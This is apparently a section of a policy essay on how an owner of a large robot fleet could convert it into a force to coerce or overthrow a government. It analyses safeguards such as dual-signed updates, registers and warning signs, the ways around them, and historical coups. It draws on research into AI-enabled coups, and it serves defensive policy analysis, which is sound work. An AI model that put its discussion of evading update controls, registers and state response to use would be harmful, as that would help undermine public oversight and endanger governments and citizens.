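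### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 six robotics organisations published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to look for technical features that would make weaponisation harder. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

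A civilian company that keeps the pledge gives up little except military sales and the time it spends checking customers. Those sales may become substantial, and Ghost Robotics, which sells to the military, did not sign. The pledge concerns weapons, so an owner could use his fleet for surveillance or switch it off without breaking the pledge.

A signatory could also abandon the pledge at any time, because no outside body enforces it. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons, which it had made in 2018 after protests over Project Maven. A change of owner can have the same effect. Clearpath had signed the pledge, but Rockwell Automation, which bought it in 2023, had not.

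A company that pledges not to arm its robots could make the pledge harder to abandon by writing it into its leases. Customers could then sue or stop paying if the company broke it. This would limit the company's freedom to take defence work later, and it might refuse for that reason, so a refusal would not be strong evidence of bad intentions.

### Oversight of weapons work and divided control

In their report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules for governments and AI developers, including government oversight of weapons development and control divided among several people or bodies. They focus mainly on advanced AI, but both ideas can also apply to a robot company.

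An oversight rule would make it an offence to work on armed robots without telling the government, even at the research stage, which arms registration exempts. Inspectors would have to prove only that the work existed, not what it was for. Robot makers would have to keep records and sometimes wait for permission, and a start-up testing a bomb-disposal robot might give up if permission took six months. An owner could get around the rule by doing no weapons work until the last moment, or by winning over the officials who oversee him. The rule would also do nothing about coercion without weapons.

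Divided control could mean that large customers buy from at least two makers. The price depends on how much experience lowers costs. If unit costs halve after three doublings of output, as in the studies Davidson and Hadshar collected, then splitting an order equally between two makers leaves each of them one doubling behind:

cost increase = 2^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 26%

A robot that cost $30,000 would then cost about $37,800. If one doubling halves costs, as ARK Invest claims, the price would double. These are upper estimates, since makers learn from one another and compete on price. An owner could get around the rule by quietly buying the second maker, though a large enough deal would require a merger filing.

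A government could also take a special share in the company, with a veto over certain decisions. The United States received such a "golden share" in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel. In a robot company, the veto could cover changes in who controls the update channel. But this would give whoever leads the government power over the fleet, and that person might be the one planning to misuse it.

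### Shared authority over updates

Shared control over software updates would address fleet conversion more directly. Each robot would install an update only if both the maker and an outsider, such as an insurer or a body chosen by customers, had digitally signed it. Car makers already work under a weaker version of this in countries that apply UN Regulation 156, where they need an approved system for managing updates and must tell the authorities about updates that affect a car's official approval.

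Each additional signature protects against a hostile update but can also delay an honest one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the owner always controls the maker's key. Each outside signatory has an independent 10% chance of approving a hostile update, because of pressure, bribery or a failure to notice, and is unavailable 5% of the time.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a hostile update gets through | Chance that an honest update has to wait |
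|---|---|---|
| Maker alone | 100% | 0% |
| Maker and one outsider | 10% | 5% |
| Maker and either of two outsiders | 19% | 0.25% |
| Maker and both of two outsiders | 1% | 9.75% |

Requiring both outsiders to sign each update protects best against the owner, but it would delay about one update in ten, including urgent repairs for robots that might injure someone. The outsiders would also need engineers who understand the software. Without such engineers, they would sign whatever the maker sent, and the chance of a hostile update getting through would be far above 10%.

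A limit on how quickly updates can spread would be easier to check. If updates could reach no more than 5% of the fleet each day, a hostile update would take at least twenty days to reach every robot, and customers would have time to notice the first ones misbehaving. An urgent safety repair would take just as long. An exception for emergencies would weaken the limit, because the owner could declare an emergency to get around it.

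Neither safeguard covers every way of controlling a robot. If the robots take instructions from an AI model on the maker's servers, the maker's owner can change their behaviour without sending an update, or withdraw a service by turning the servers off. To prevent a shutdown, leases could require robots to keep working for, say, thirty days without contact with the maker. But this would make it harder to lock stolen robots, as someone did with the tractors taken from Melitopol, and theft is a much more common problem than an owner misusing his company's robots.

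From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products sold in the EU to fix security flaws, where appropriate through automatic updates that are on by default. This is sensible protection against hackers, but it also means more customers will install whatever the maker sends.

### A register of robots

In the United States, owners of all but the lightest drones must register them with the Federal Aviation Administration, and most registered drones must broadcast their identity and position in flight. No similar register exists for ground robots. A register that recorded who makes, owns and controls each large robot, and roughly where it works, would show a build-up of leased machines around government buildings. Commercial drone owners have paid $5 to register each drone for three years. At that price, registering the example company's fleet would cost $500,000,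 about half a day's lease income.

The company would probably mind revealing where its customers are more than paying the fee. Competitors and hackers would want that information. So would an official planning a coup, who could use it to decide which machines to seize. Keeping the register with a court or an independent agency would reduce that danger.

An owner could file false reports. If he gave false locations for 2% of his robots and inspectors visited 100 entries at random, the chance that they would find at least one false entry is

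1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

Inspectors who work from the register cannot find a robot that is not on it. Self-reported lists are often incomplete. When Huawei filed a list of its subsidiaries with the FCC in 2023, it left out HiSilicon, its chip company, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). To find missing robots, inspectors would have to compare the number on the register with the number the factory built.

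### Signs of conversion

That comparison is also the best way to find a fleet larger than the business needs:

unexplained robots = robots built − added to leases − replacements for worn-out machines − spares and test machines

Suppose the example company builds 60,000 robots in a year. It adds 40,000 to its leases, uses 8,000 to replace worn-out machines and keeps 5,000 as spares or for testing. The remaining 7,000 need an explanation. It could be an innocent one, such as poor sales or a training centre like Tesla's planned academy, which could easily hold that many. Inspectors could check a claim about training by asking for the data and the electricity bills.

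Other signs differ in how easily an honest business could explain them, and in who would see them.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Buying munitions or military radios without a defence customer | Preparing a bid for a contract | Suppliers, licensing officials |
| Leasing robots below cost near government buildings | A sales campaign in the capital | Competitors, lenders |
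| Storing charged batteries and vehicles to move robots | A disaster-relief service | Site staff, insurers |
| Hiring many remote operators | Helping robots with difficult tasks | Recruiters, the operators |
| Sending updates without the usual tests | An urgent security flaw | Software engineers |
| Keeping far more video from offices than from warehouses | Training AI on office work | Data staff, privacy regulators |
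| Removing customers' ability to switch robots off | A safety fault in the switch | Customers |

Buying munitions is a weak warning sign at a firm that already has a defence contract, but a firm that makes only warehouse robots would struggle to explain the purchase, and suppliers would probably ask questions. Signs are also stronger in combination. Unsold robots may only reflect a bad year, but a company that also moves them to the capital and hires operators for them has to explain why they are there.

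Inspectors can act on warning signs only if they see them early enough. Buying weapons and building surplus robots take months, and outsiders can see both. If an owner converts a fleet without using weapons, the only signs may be in the software or stored video, where only staff would see them, perhaps days before the owner acts. American law protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, and they can receive a reward. An engineer at a private robot company who reported a strange order for a software update would have weaker protection. Extending the stronger protection to such engineers would be one of the cheaper ways to gain warning time, though it would not help if the company had replaced them with an AI system.

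## How much force would be needed and whether the state would act in time

A warning from a supplier or an engineer helps only if the government acts on it before the owner has enough force to win. How much force he needs depends on his goal, and the numbers that writers quote from past coups are surprisingly small.

### The small forces behind past coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a group can seize a state without matching the whole army, as long as it can stop the rest of the army from intervening. They cite three examples from the political scientist Erica De Bruin. In Gabon, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba. In Dahomey (now Benin), 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo in 1967, and in Ghana, 10 soldiers carried out the 1981 coup. If such numbers applied to robots, the 2,250 machines that the example company might bring onto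 the streets for one evening would be more than enough.

The Gabon coup is a good reason to doubt that they apply. It took place in February 1964, not 1963 as Davidson and colleagues write. Gabon's army had about 600 men, so a force of 150 was a quarter of its size. The plotters were soldiers, gendarmes and police officers. One lieutenant apparently told his company that it was going on ordinary night manoeuvres, and gendarmes on duty passed the operation off as an exercise. The chief of staff had already told President M'ba that an unusual number of troops were outside the capital, but M'ba was not concerned. The plotters dragged him out of bed at gunpoint and took the radio station without firing a shot.

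Soldiers can move around a capital at night for ordinary reasons, but there is no ordinary reason for several hundred warehouse robots to walk towards a parliament. The robots also have no colleagues among the guards, and no guard is used to taking orders from them.

M'ba was also back in office two days later. The plotters had not arrested the vice-president, who signed a backdated request for French help, and French paratroopers then removed the new government. So one of the three examples is a coup that failed as soon as foreign troops arrived.

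Choosing the smallest successful forces also gives only a minimum, and a plotter could not count on succeeding with a force that small. By one count, 245 of 491 coup attempts since 1950 succeeded. Coups are usually defined as attempts by the military or other people inside the state, so the record does not include attempts by an outsider with machines. A student study published by LSE, which covers 150 countries over four decades, found that the best predictor of a coup was how much influence the armed forces already had in government, which was more than six times as important as the next factor. A robot company's founder starts without that influence, although a large defence contract might bring him some.

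### Why other soldiers stand aside

Coup forces can be tiny because the other soldiers usually don't fight them. Naunihal Singh gives the fullest explanation in his book *Seizing Power*, which the historian Danny Orbach reviews in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. Officers may disagree about who should govern, but most would rather accept a government they oppose than fight a civil war, so each backs whichever side he thinks the others will back. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their own politics had little to do with their decision.

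A simple version of the choice facing one officer has two possible losses. If he goes along with a coup that fails, he loses *a*, which might be years in prison. If he resists a coup that succeeds, he loses *b*. He does better to go along whenever

his estimate of the coup's chance of success > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

If the two losses are equal, he goes along once he thinks the coup will probably succeed, so plotters try to raise his estimate of its chances. "The most important thing is that a coup has to appear to be inevitable", Singh told WNYC Studios. Singh also uses this to explain why coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, who find it harder to persuade others that the outcome is settled.

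An officer would be more willing to resist a coup carried out by robots. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz's review in The Strategy Bridge, highlights Singh's finding that officers dislike firing on fellow soldiers and will not sacrifice their men to a lost cause. Officers would not have the same reluctance to fire on robots, so they would find it easier to resist a company's machines than another regiment. If backing a failed coup were three times as bad for an officer as resisting a successful one, he would go along only if he thought the coup at least 75% likely to succeed. His estimate would also start low, because he has no reason to expect his fellow officers to side with a warehouse-robot firm.

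On the other hand, an owner whose robots reliably ran his software would not have to fear that they would desert or disobey him. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance, but they called off the attack on parliament after becoming almost certain that their troops would disobey. If the soldiers sent against the owner's machines expected heavy losses, their officers' unwillingness to sacrifice them would also help him.

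Most criticisms of Singh's theory make a company's chances of seizing power look worse. Orbach objects that seven of the eight case studies come from Ghana and that the data start in 1950, which leaves out coups in which people's beliefs about who had the right to rule mattered a great deal. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied large parts of central Tokyo. Some senior generals sympathised until the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt, which collapsed in three days. In Turkey in 2016, rebels took over a major television station, but President Erdoğan was still free and spoke to the country by phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. If legitimacy matters this much, a robot maker would be at a large disadvantage compared with any general.

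Many governments also protect themselves from their own armies by keeping rival forces, such as a presidential guard or an armed police, which political scientists call counterbalancing. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) combined data on security forces in many countries with sixteen case studies and found that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist. A private robot force would need soldiers and police officers to stand aside, but nearly all of them would have a reason to resist, since the robots could replace them.

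### Holding a capital and holding a country

Seizing the presidential palace is not enough to control a country. On 7 December 2025, soldiers announced on Benin's national television that they had deposed President Patrice Talon, but they had not captured him (The Soufan Center, 2025). According to an AFP report in SpaceWar, Talon kept some loyal troops and partial control of the country, and he called on Nigeria, which sent jets and soldiers. No foreign army would rescue an American government, but most American troops are stationed outside Washington, and the fifty states have their own national guards.

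A successful coup avoids the problem of occupation because police officers, judges and tax collectors go back to work under the new ruler. The strategist Edward Luttwak writes in the preface to the revised edition of *Coup d'État* that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use their guns much and that they fail completely if civil war follows.

A founder whom officials refused to obey would have to hold the country by force. Military planners have often used a rule of thumb of about 20 security personnel for every 1,000 residents in a place that resists. Other planners doubt that any fixed ratio works, but it gives a sense of scale:

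Washington: 700,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 14,000

United States: 340 million × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 6.8 million

If a robot worked for two hours and then charged for two, each post would need two robots, so Washington alone would need 28,000. The example company's whole fleet of 100,000 would be less than 1% of the 13.6 million needed for the whole country. The American armed forces could not occupy the country at that ratio either, since they have about 1.3 million people on active duty. A private robot force is therefore dangerous mainly because it could bring about a quick surrender, after which existing institutions would govern.

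An owner who only wants to deter a prosecution, by threatening to switch off his customers' robots, needs no machines on the streets.

### The timing condition

A state stops a conversion before it produces a usable force if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < conversion time.

In other words, the government must decide and act within its warning time.

The two factory conversions worked out earlier for a force of 10,000 machines took ten months in the slow case and three and a half in the fast one. Suppose the government needs five months to decide, about as long as Britain took to nationalise the failing bank Northern Rock in 2007–08, and another month to act. If a supplier reports an odd purchase three months into the slow conversion, the government finishes after nine months, one month before the conversion is complete. If somebody raises the alarm one month into the fast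 conversion, the government finishes after seven months, twice as long as the owner needed.

How early somebody notices is partly luck. If the chance of noticing is the same each month, *h*, then

chance that the state is in time = 1 − (1 − *h*)^(conversion time − time to decide and act).

If the state takes longer to decide and act than the conversion takes, it has no chance of acting in time. The table uses the invented 20% monthly chance of noticing from earlier sections.

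| Time to decide and act | Slow conversion (10 months) | Fast conversion (3.5 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 87% | 43% |
| 3 months | 79% | 11% |
| 6 months | 59% | 0% |

Suppose the government could either double its monthly chance of noticing a conversion to 40% or respond faster. In the slow case, a government that takes six months to respond gains more from better monitoring, which raises its chance of acting in time from 59% to 87%. Halving its response time raises that chance only to 79%. In the fast case, where conversion takes three and a half months, a government that takes three months to respond gains more from speed. Better monitoring raises its chance from 11% to 23%, while cutting its response time to one month raises it to 43%. If the government needs six months to respond, better monitoring doesn't help in the fast case, because the conversion would finish first.

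Converting the leased fleet to surveillance or shutting it down takes hours or days, and hardly any government could notice, decide and act in that time. Only measures already in place, such as shared control over updates, would protect the state.

A strong state does not have to stop the conversion before it is finished. If the owner finishes arming his 10,000 robots in the United States, he still has to fight the American army or frighten the government into giving way. In a small country with a weak army, finishing the conversion may be enough for him to win.

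### Why deciding can take longer than noticing

The signs of a conversion come early but look innocent, so officials may spend most of the warning time arguing about them. The courts and customers that protect a lawful, popular firm as it grows would also slow any decision to act against it, especially if the economy depended on its robots. Similarly, in the German case, foreign governments knew about the illegal air force and mostly left it alone.

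Davidson and colleagues list further obstacles. Antitrust suits often take years, and a law aimed at one company invites a legal challenge. An executive can hide his economic power in subsidiaries or in companies that his allies own, and he can lobby for delay, since blocking a political decision is usually easier than getting one made.

The American case against Google's search business is an example of slow state action. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, a judge found an illegal monopoly in August 2024, and a year later he declined to break the company up. TikTok is a more worrying example because the government had already decided to force a sale. In April 2024 Congress gave the app's Chinese owner until January 2025 to sell its American business, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. The app had about 170 million American users. The president repeatedly put off enforcement,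 and the deal closed about a year late.

Governments can also act very quickly. On a Saturday in April 2025, the British Parliament returned from recess and passed a law that day letting ministers direct British Steel, whose Chinese owner was preparing to close the country's last blast furnaces. The danger was obvious and few members disagreed. Having a law already in place also helps. Parliament had to pass a new law to nationalise the bank Northern Rock, but when Bradford & Bingley failed seven months later, the government used the same law to nationalise most of it over a weekend.

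The case of a robot company partway through military conversion would probably resemble TikTok's more than British Steel's, because the harm would still be hypothetical and the service popular. The person who has to decide may also be a political ally of the owner, and could then put off the decision indefinitely.

### The powers available

The American government has several ways to stop the example company. The times below are rough and start when officials agree to use each power.

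| Power | What it would do | Time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest and search | Remove the owner and the people helping him | Hours to days | Needs evidence of a crime |
| Temporary court order | Freeze updates or deliveries for up to 14 days | About a day | The engineers have to obey it |
| Cutting electricity or mobile traffic | Stop factories, chargers and remote control | Hours | Harms customers and neighbours |
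| Emergency requisition | Put factories or robots under government orders | Days | Unclear legal basis in peacetime |
| Nationalisation | Replace the owner | Weeks to months | Needs a law and compensation |
| Break-up | Divide control among several firms | Years | Needs proof of illegal monopoly |

American law gives the president less power to requisition property than people tend to assume. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. The Defense Production Act still lets a president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, but its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. Another emergency law, which presidents use to freeze assets, applies only to foreign threats and foreign interests in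 property, so it doesn't cover a purely domestic firm. The police and the army would respond to an owner who had begun to attack the state, regardless of property law, but by then the owner would already have converted the robots or drones to military use.

Cutting off electricity is quicker and needs fewer people to cooperate. The robot factory would stop at once, and the humanoids would stop within two or three hours, when their batteries ran down. But leased robots charge in customers' warehouses, so the government would have to cut power there too. A large data centre usually has generators with fuel for a day or more, so the servers that direct the robots might keep running after the robots stop. American emergency powers over electricity exist mainly to keep supplies running, and disconnecting a single customer would probably take a court order.

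Several of these powers are useless against an owner who threatens to withdraw a service, because using them would itself cut off the service. The government would instead need a way to keep the robots running without him, which means controlling the update keys and having engineers who know how to use them. This carries the same risk as a golden share, since whoever leads the government would then command the fleet.

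### The danger of provoking the conversion

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented scenario. A company automates its own AI research and then most other work, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots on a huge scale. Its chief executive runs the business lawfully until the government, fearing monopoly power, tries to break it up. He then orders his robots to manufacture tiny drones for use against key officials and declares himself acting head of state.

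The scenario assumes machines far beyond today's, but the owner's reasoning does not depend on them. Once a break-up begins, he expects to grow weaker every month. The government may promise to leave him rich and free afterwards, but he cannot enforce that promise once he has lost his fleet. If he is ever going to use force, his best moment is before the break-up takes effect. An antitrust suit is probably the worst way to threaten him, because it reveals the government's aim years before it achieves anything.

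Governments that create rival forces to protect themselves from their armies face a similar problem. De Bruin told Hamilton College, where she teaches, that this counterbalancing does not deter coup attempts. It can provoke them by causing resentment in the armed forces, and it raises the risk that an attempt becomes a civil war.

Whether a threat makes the state safer depends on how much better prepared the state is once it has made the threat. Let *u* be the chance that the owner tries to convert if officials leave him alone, and *v* the chance if they threaten him. Let *s* be the chance that the state stops him when it is unprepared, and *r* the chance when it has prepared for the threat's effects. Threatening him is safer only if

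*v* × (1 − *r*) < *u* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of owners would attempt a military conversion if left alone and 5% would if threatened. If an unprepared state stops 40% of attempts, the chance that an owner left alone succeeds is 0.6%. If a prepared state threatens the owner and stops 80% of attempts, the chance rises to 1%. The state would have to stop more than 88% of attempts for the threat to lower the risk. Nobody knows how a threat would change a real owner's behaviour.

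The inequality also leaves out what happens later. An owner whom the government leaves alone may be much harder to stop in five years, when his fleet is ten times larger. An owner could also exploit the government's fear of provoking him, and every large firm could use the same argument against ordinary regulation. Three ways of acting reduce the provocation:

- The government could secure the fastest lever first. If a court froze software updates in the same hour as the government filed its suit, the owner would lose the means of fleet conversion before he could react.
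- It could pass rules that apply to every robot maker while the fleets are still small, so that no founder has much to defend yet.
- It could make losing bearable by paying a fair price, letting him keep part of the business and giving those promises legal force.

Many people will see the last of these as a reward for being dangerous, and they have a point, because a founder who knows that governments pay well to avoid trouble has a reason to seem dangerous.

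### The English East India Company

The best-known business that acquired an army is the East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia. It built fortified trading posts on the Indian coast and hired guards for them. In the 1740s, while fighting its French rival, it began to train Indian infantry in European methods. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of roughly 200,000 men, most of them Indian, and governed much of the subcontinent.

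When the East India Company turned to force in Bengal, the state acted in time. The nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, objected in 1756 when the Company strengthened its fort at Calcutta, and he captured the city that June. He had met the timing condition by noticing the threat, deciding and acting quickly. But the Company had troops in Madras, more than 1,000 km away, and sent them by sea with the help of the Royal Navy. They retook Calcutta in January 1757. In June, Robert Clive met the nawab at Plassey with about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000. A large part of the nawab's army stood still because its commander, Mir Jafar, had agreed beforehand to replace the nawab. Clive's small force won because an insider had settled the outcome for the others, much as coordination theory predicts.

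The comparison between the East India Company and a robot company is weakest on geography, because the East India Company could rebuild its strength beyond the nawab's reach. A modern firm would need factories and a fleet abroad, and probably a friendly foreign navy, to do the same. The Company also had soldiers long before 1756, so its fort was an obvious military warning sign.

Events moved more slowly in the British case and were much less dangerous to Britain. The East India Company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, and from 1767 it paid the British Treasury £400,000 a year, which gave ministers a stake in its conquests. Parliament first regulated the Company's government in India in 1773, when the Company was nearly bankrupt and needed a loan. A stronger bill failed in the House of Lords in 1783 after the king opposed it, and the ministry fell. A government board did not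 gain real supervision of the Company's political and military affairs until 1784, 27 years after the Battle of Plassey.

After that, Parliament had an unusually good way to reduce the Company's powers. The Company's charter expired about every twenty years, so ministers could attach conditions to renewal without having to prove misconduct. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and all its trading in 1833, leaving a private company that governed an empire on the Crown's behalf. In 1857 much of the Company's Indian army rebelled. The next year Parliament transferred the Company's territories and troops to the Crown, and in 1874 it dissolved the Company.

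Britain took control of the East India Company's army, which was larger than its own peacetime army, without fighting the Company for it. But that army was months from London by sea and depended on the Royal Navy. The Company's directors belonged to the British elite, and its owners had no reason to attack a Parliament in which many of them sat. A robot fleet in American warehouses would be much closer to the government it might threaten. The Company's expiring charter is a more useful precedent. If a licence to run a very large fleet lapsed every five years unless the government renewed it, government delay would hurt the owner instead of helping him, although lenders would charge more because the business might lose its licence.

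### Wagner

Wagner, the Russian mercenary company, was armed from the beginning, so it is not a case of conversion, but it illustrates the last stage of the argument, in which a private force turns on the state that let it grow. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had made his money from state catering contracts, founded it around 2014. Russian law did not permit private armies, and he denied any connection until 2022. Wagner then recruited openly, including in prisons, and American officials put its strength in Ukraine at about 50,000 at its peak. After Wagner's 2023 mutiny, President Putin said the state had paid its fighters over 86 billion roubles (about $1 billion) in a year. *Russia after the Wagner Mutiny* (2023), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes this arrangement as the Kremlin's gamble with the monopoly on violence.

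In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. He mutinied about a week before the deadline. An opinion article on the American news site Common Dreams treats Putin's backing for the order as the probable trigger, and says Prigozhin had good reason to fear that his enemies in the ministry would destroy him unless he moved first. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, argues that he wanted to renegotiate his position with the state and never meant to topple it. On either reading, Wagner is evidence that a government risks provoking a private force if it sets a date for taking it over and leaves it armed until then.

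On 24 June Wagner took the southern city of Rostov-on-Don and its military headquarters without firing a shot. A column then drove most of the way to Moscow, and its fighters shot down several aircraft. Chatham House's *Putin has limited options after the Prigozhin mutiny* (2023) puts the force at around 10,000 and claims that American officials knew of the preparations in advance while Putin did not, because parts of the Russian security services were colluding. Press reports at the time suggested that the security service learned of the plan about two days before. Either way, the warning mattered only if it reached someone willing to act on it. A domestic robot regulator could fail in the same way if its staff hoped to work for the company it regulated.

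Most Russian units neither joined Prigozhin nor got in his way, but he needed them to join, because by the rule of thumb used above, holding Moscow, a city of 13 million people, would have taken about 260,000 men. International Crisis Group (2023) describes a negotiation that lasted until Wagner was about to enter the city, where security forces had reportedly set up defences. That evening the Kremlin announced a deal, brokered by the Belarusian president, that gave Prigozhin's men an amnesty. The mutiny had lasted less than 24 hours (Peter Rutland, *Prigozhin’s aborted rebellion exposes Putin as impotent false strongman*, 2023). Two months later Prigozhin died in a plane crash. The Kremlin denied involvement, but many Western officials did not believe the denial.

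The Russian state therefore survived even though it did not act in time. It bargained for a day, and the threat ended because the rest of the army did not change sides. A founder who asked his engineers to send hostile software could expect less sympathy from soldiers than Prigozhin, whose men had fought beside the troops they met on the road. He would also lack Prigozhin's weapons, combat experience and wartime fame. But his force could be harder to break up. Wagner's fighters could take an amnesty and go home, and thousands of them later signed contracts with the defence ministry, whereas the example company's robots would keep operating until their owner or his engineers gave up or their batteries ran out.
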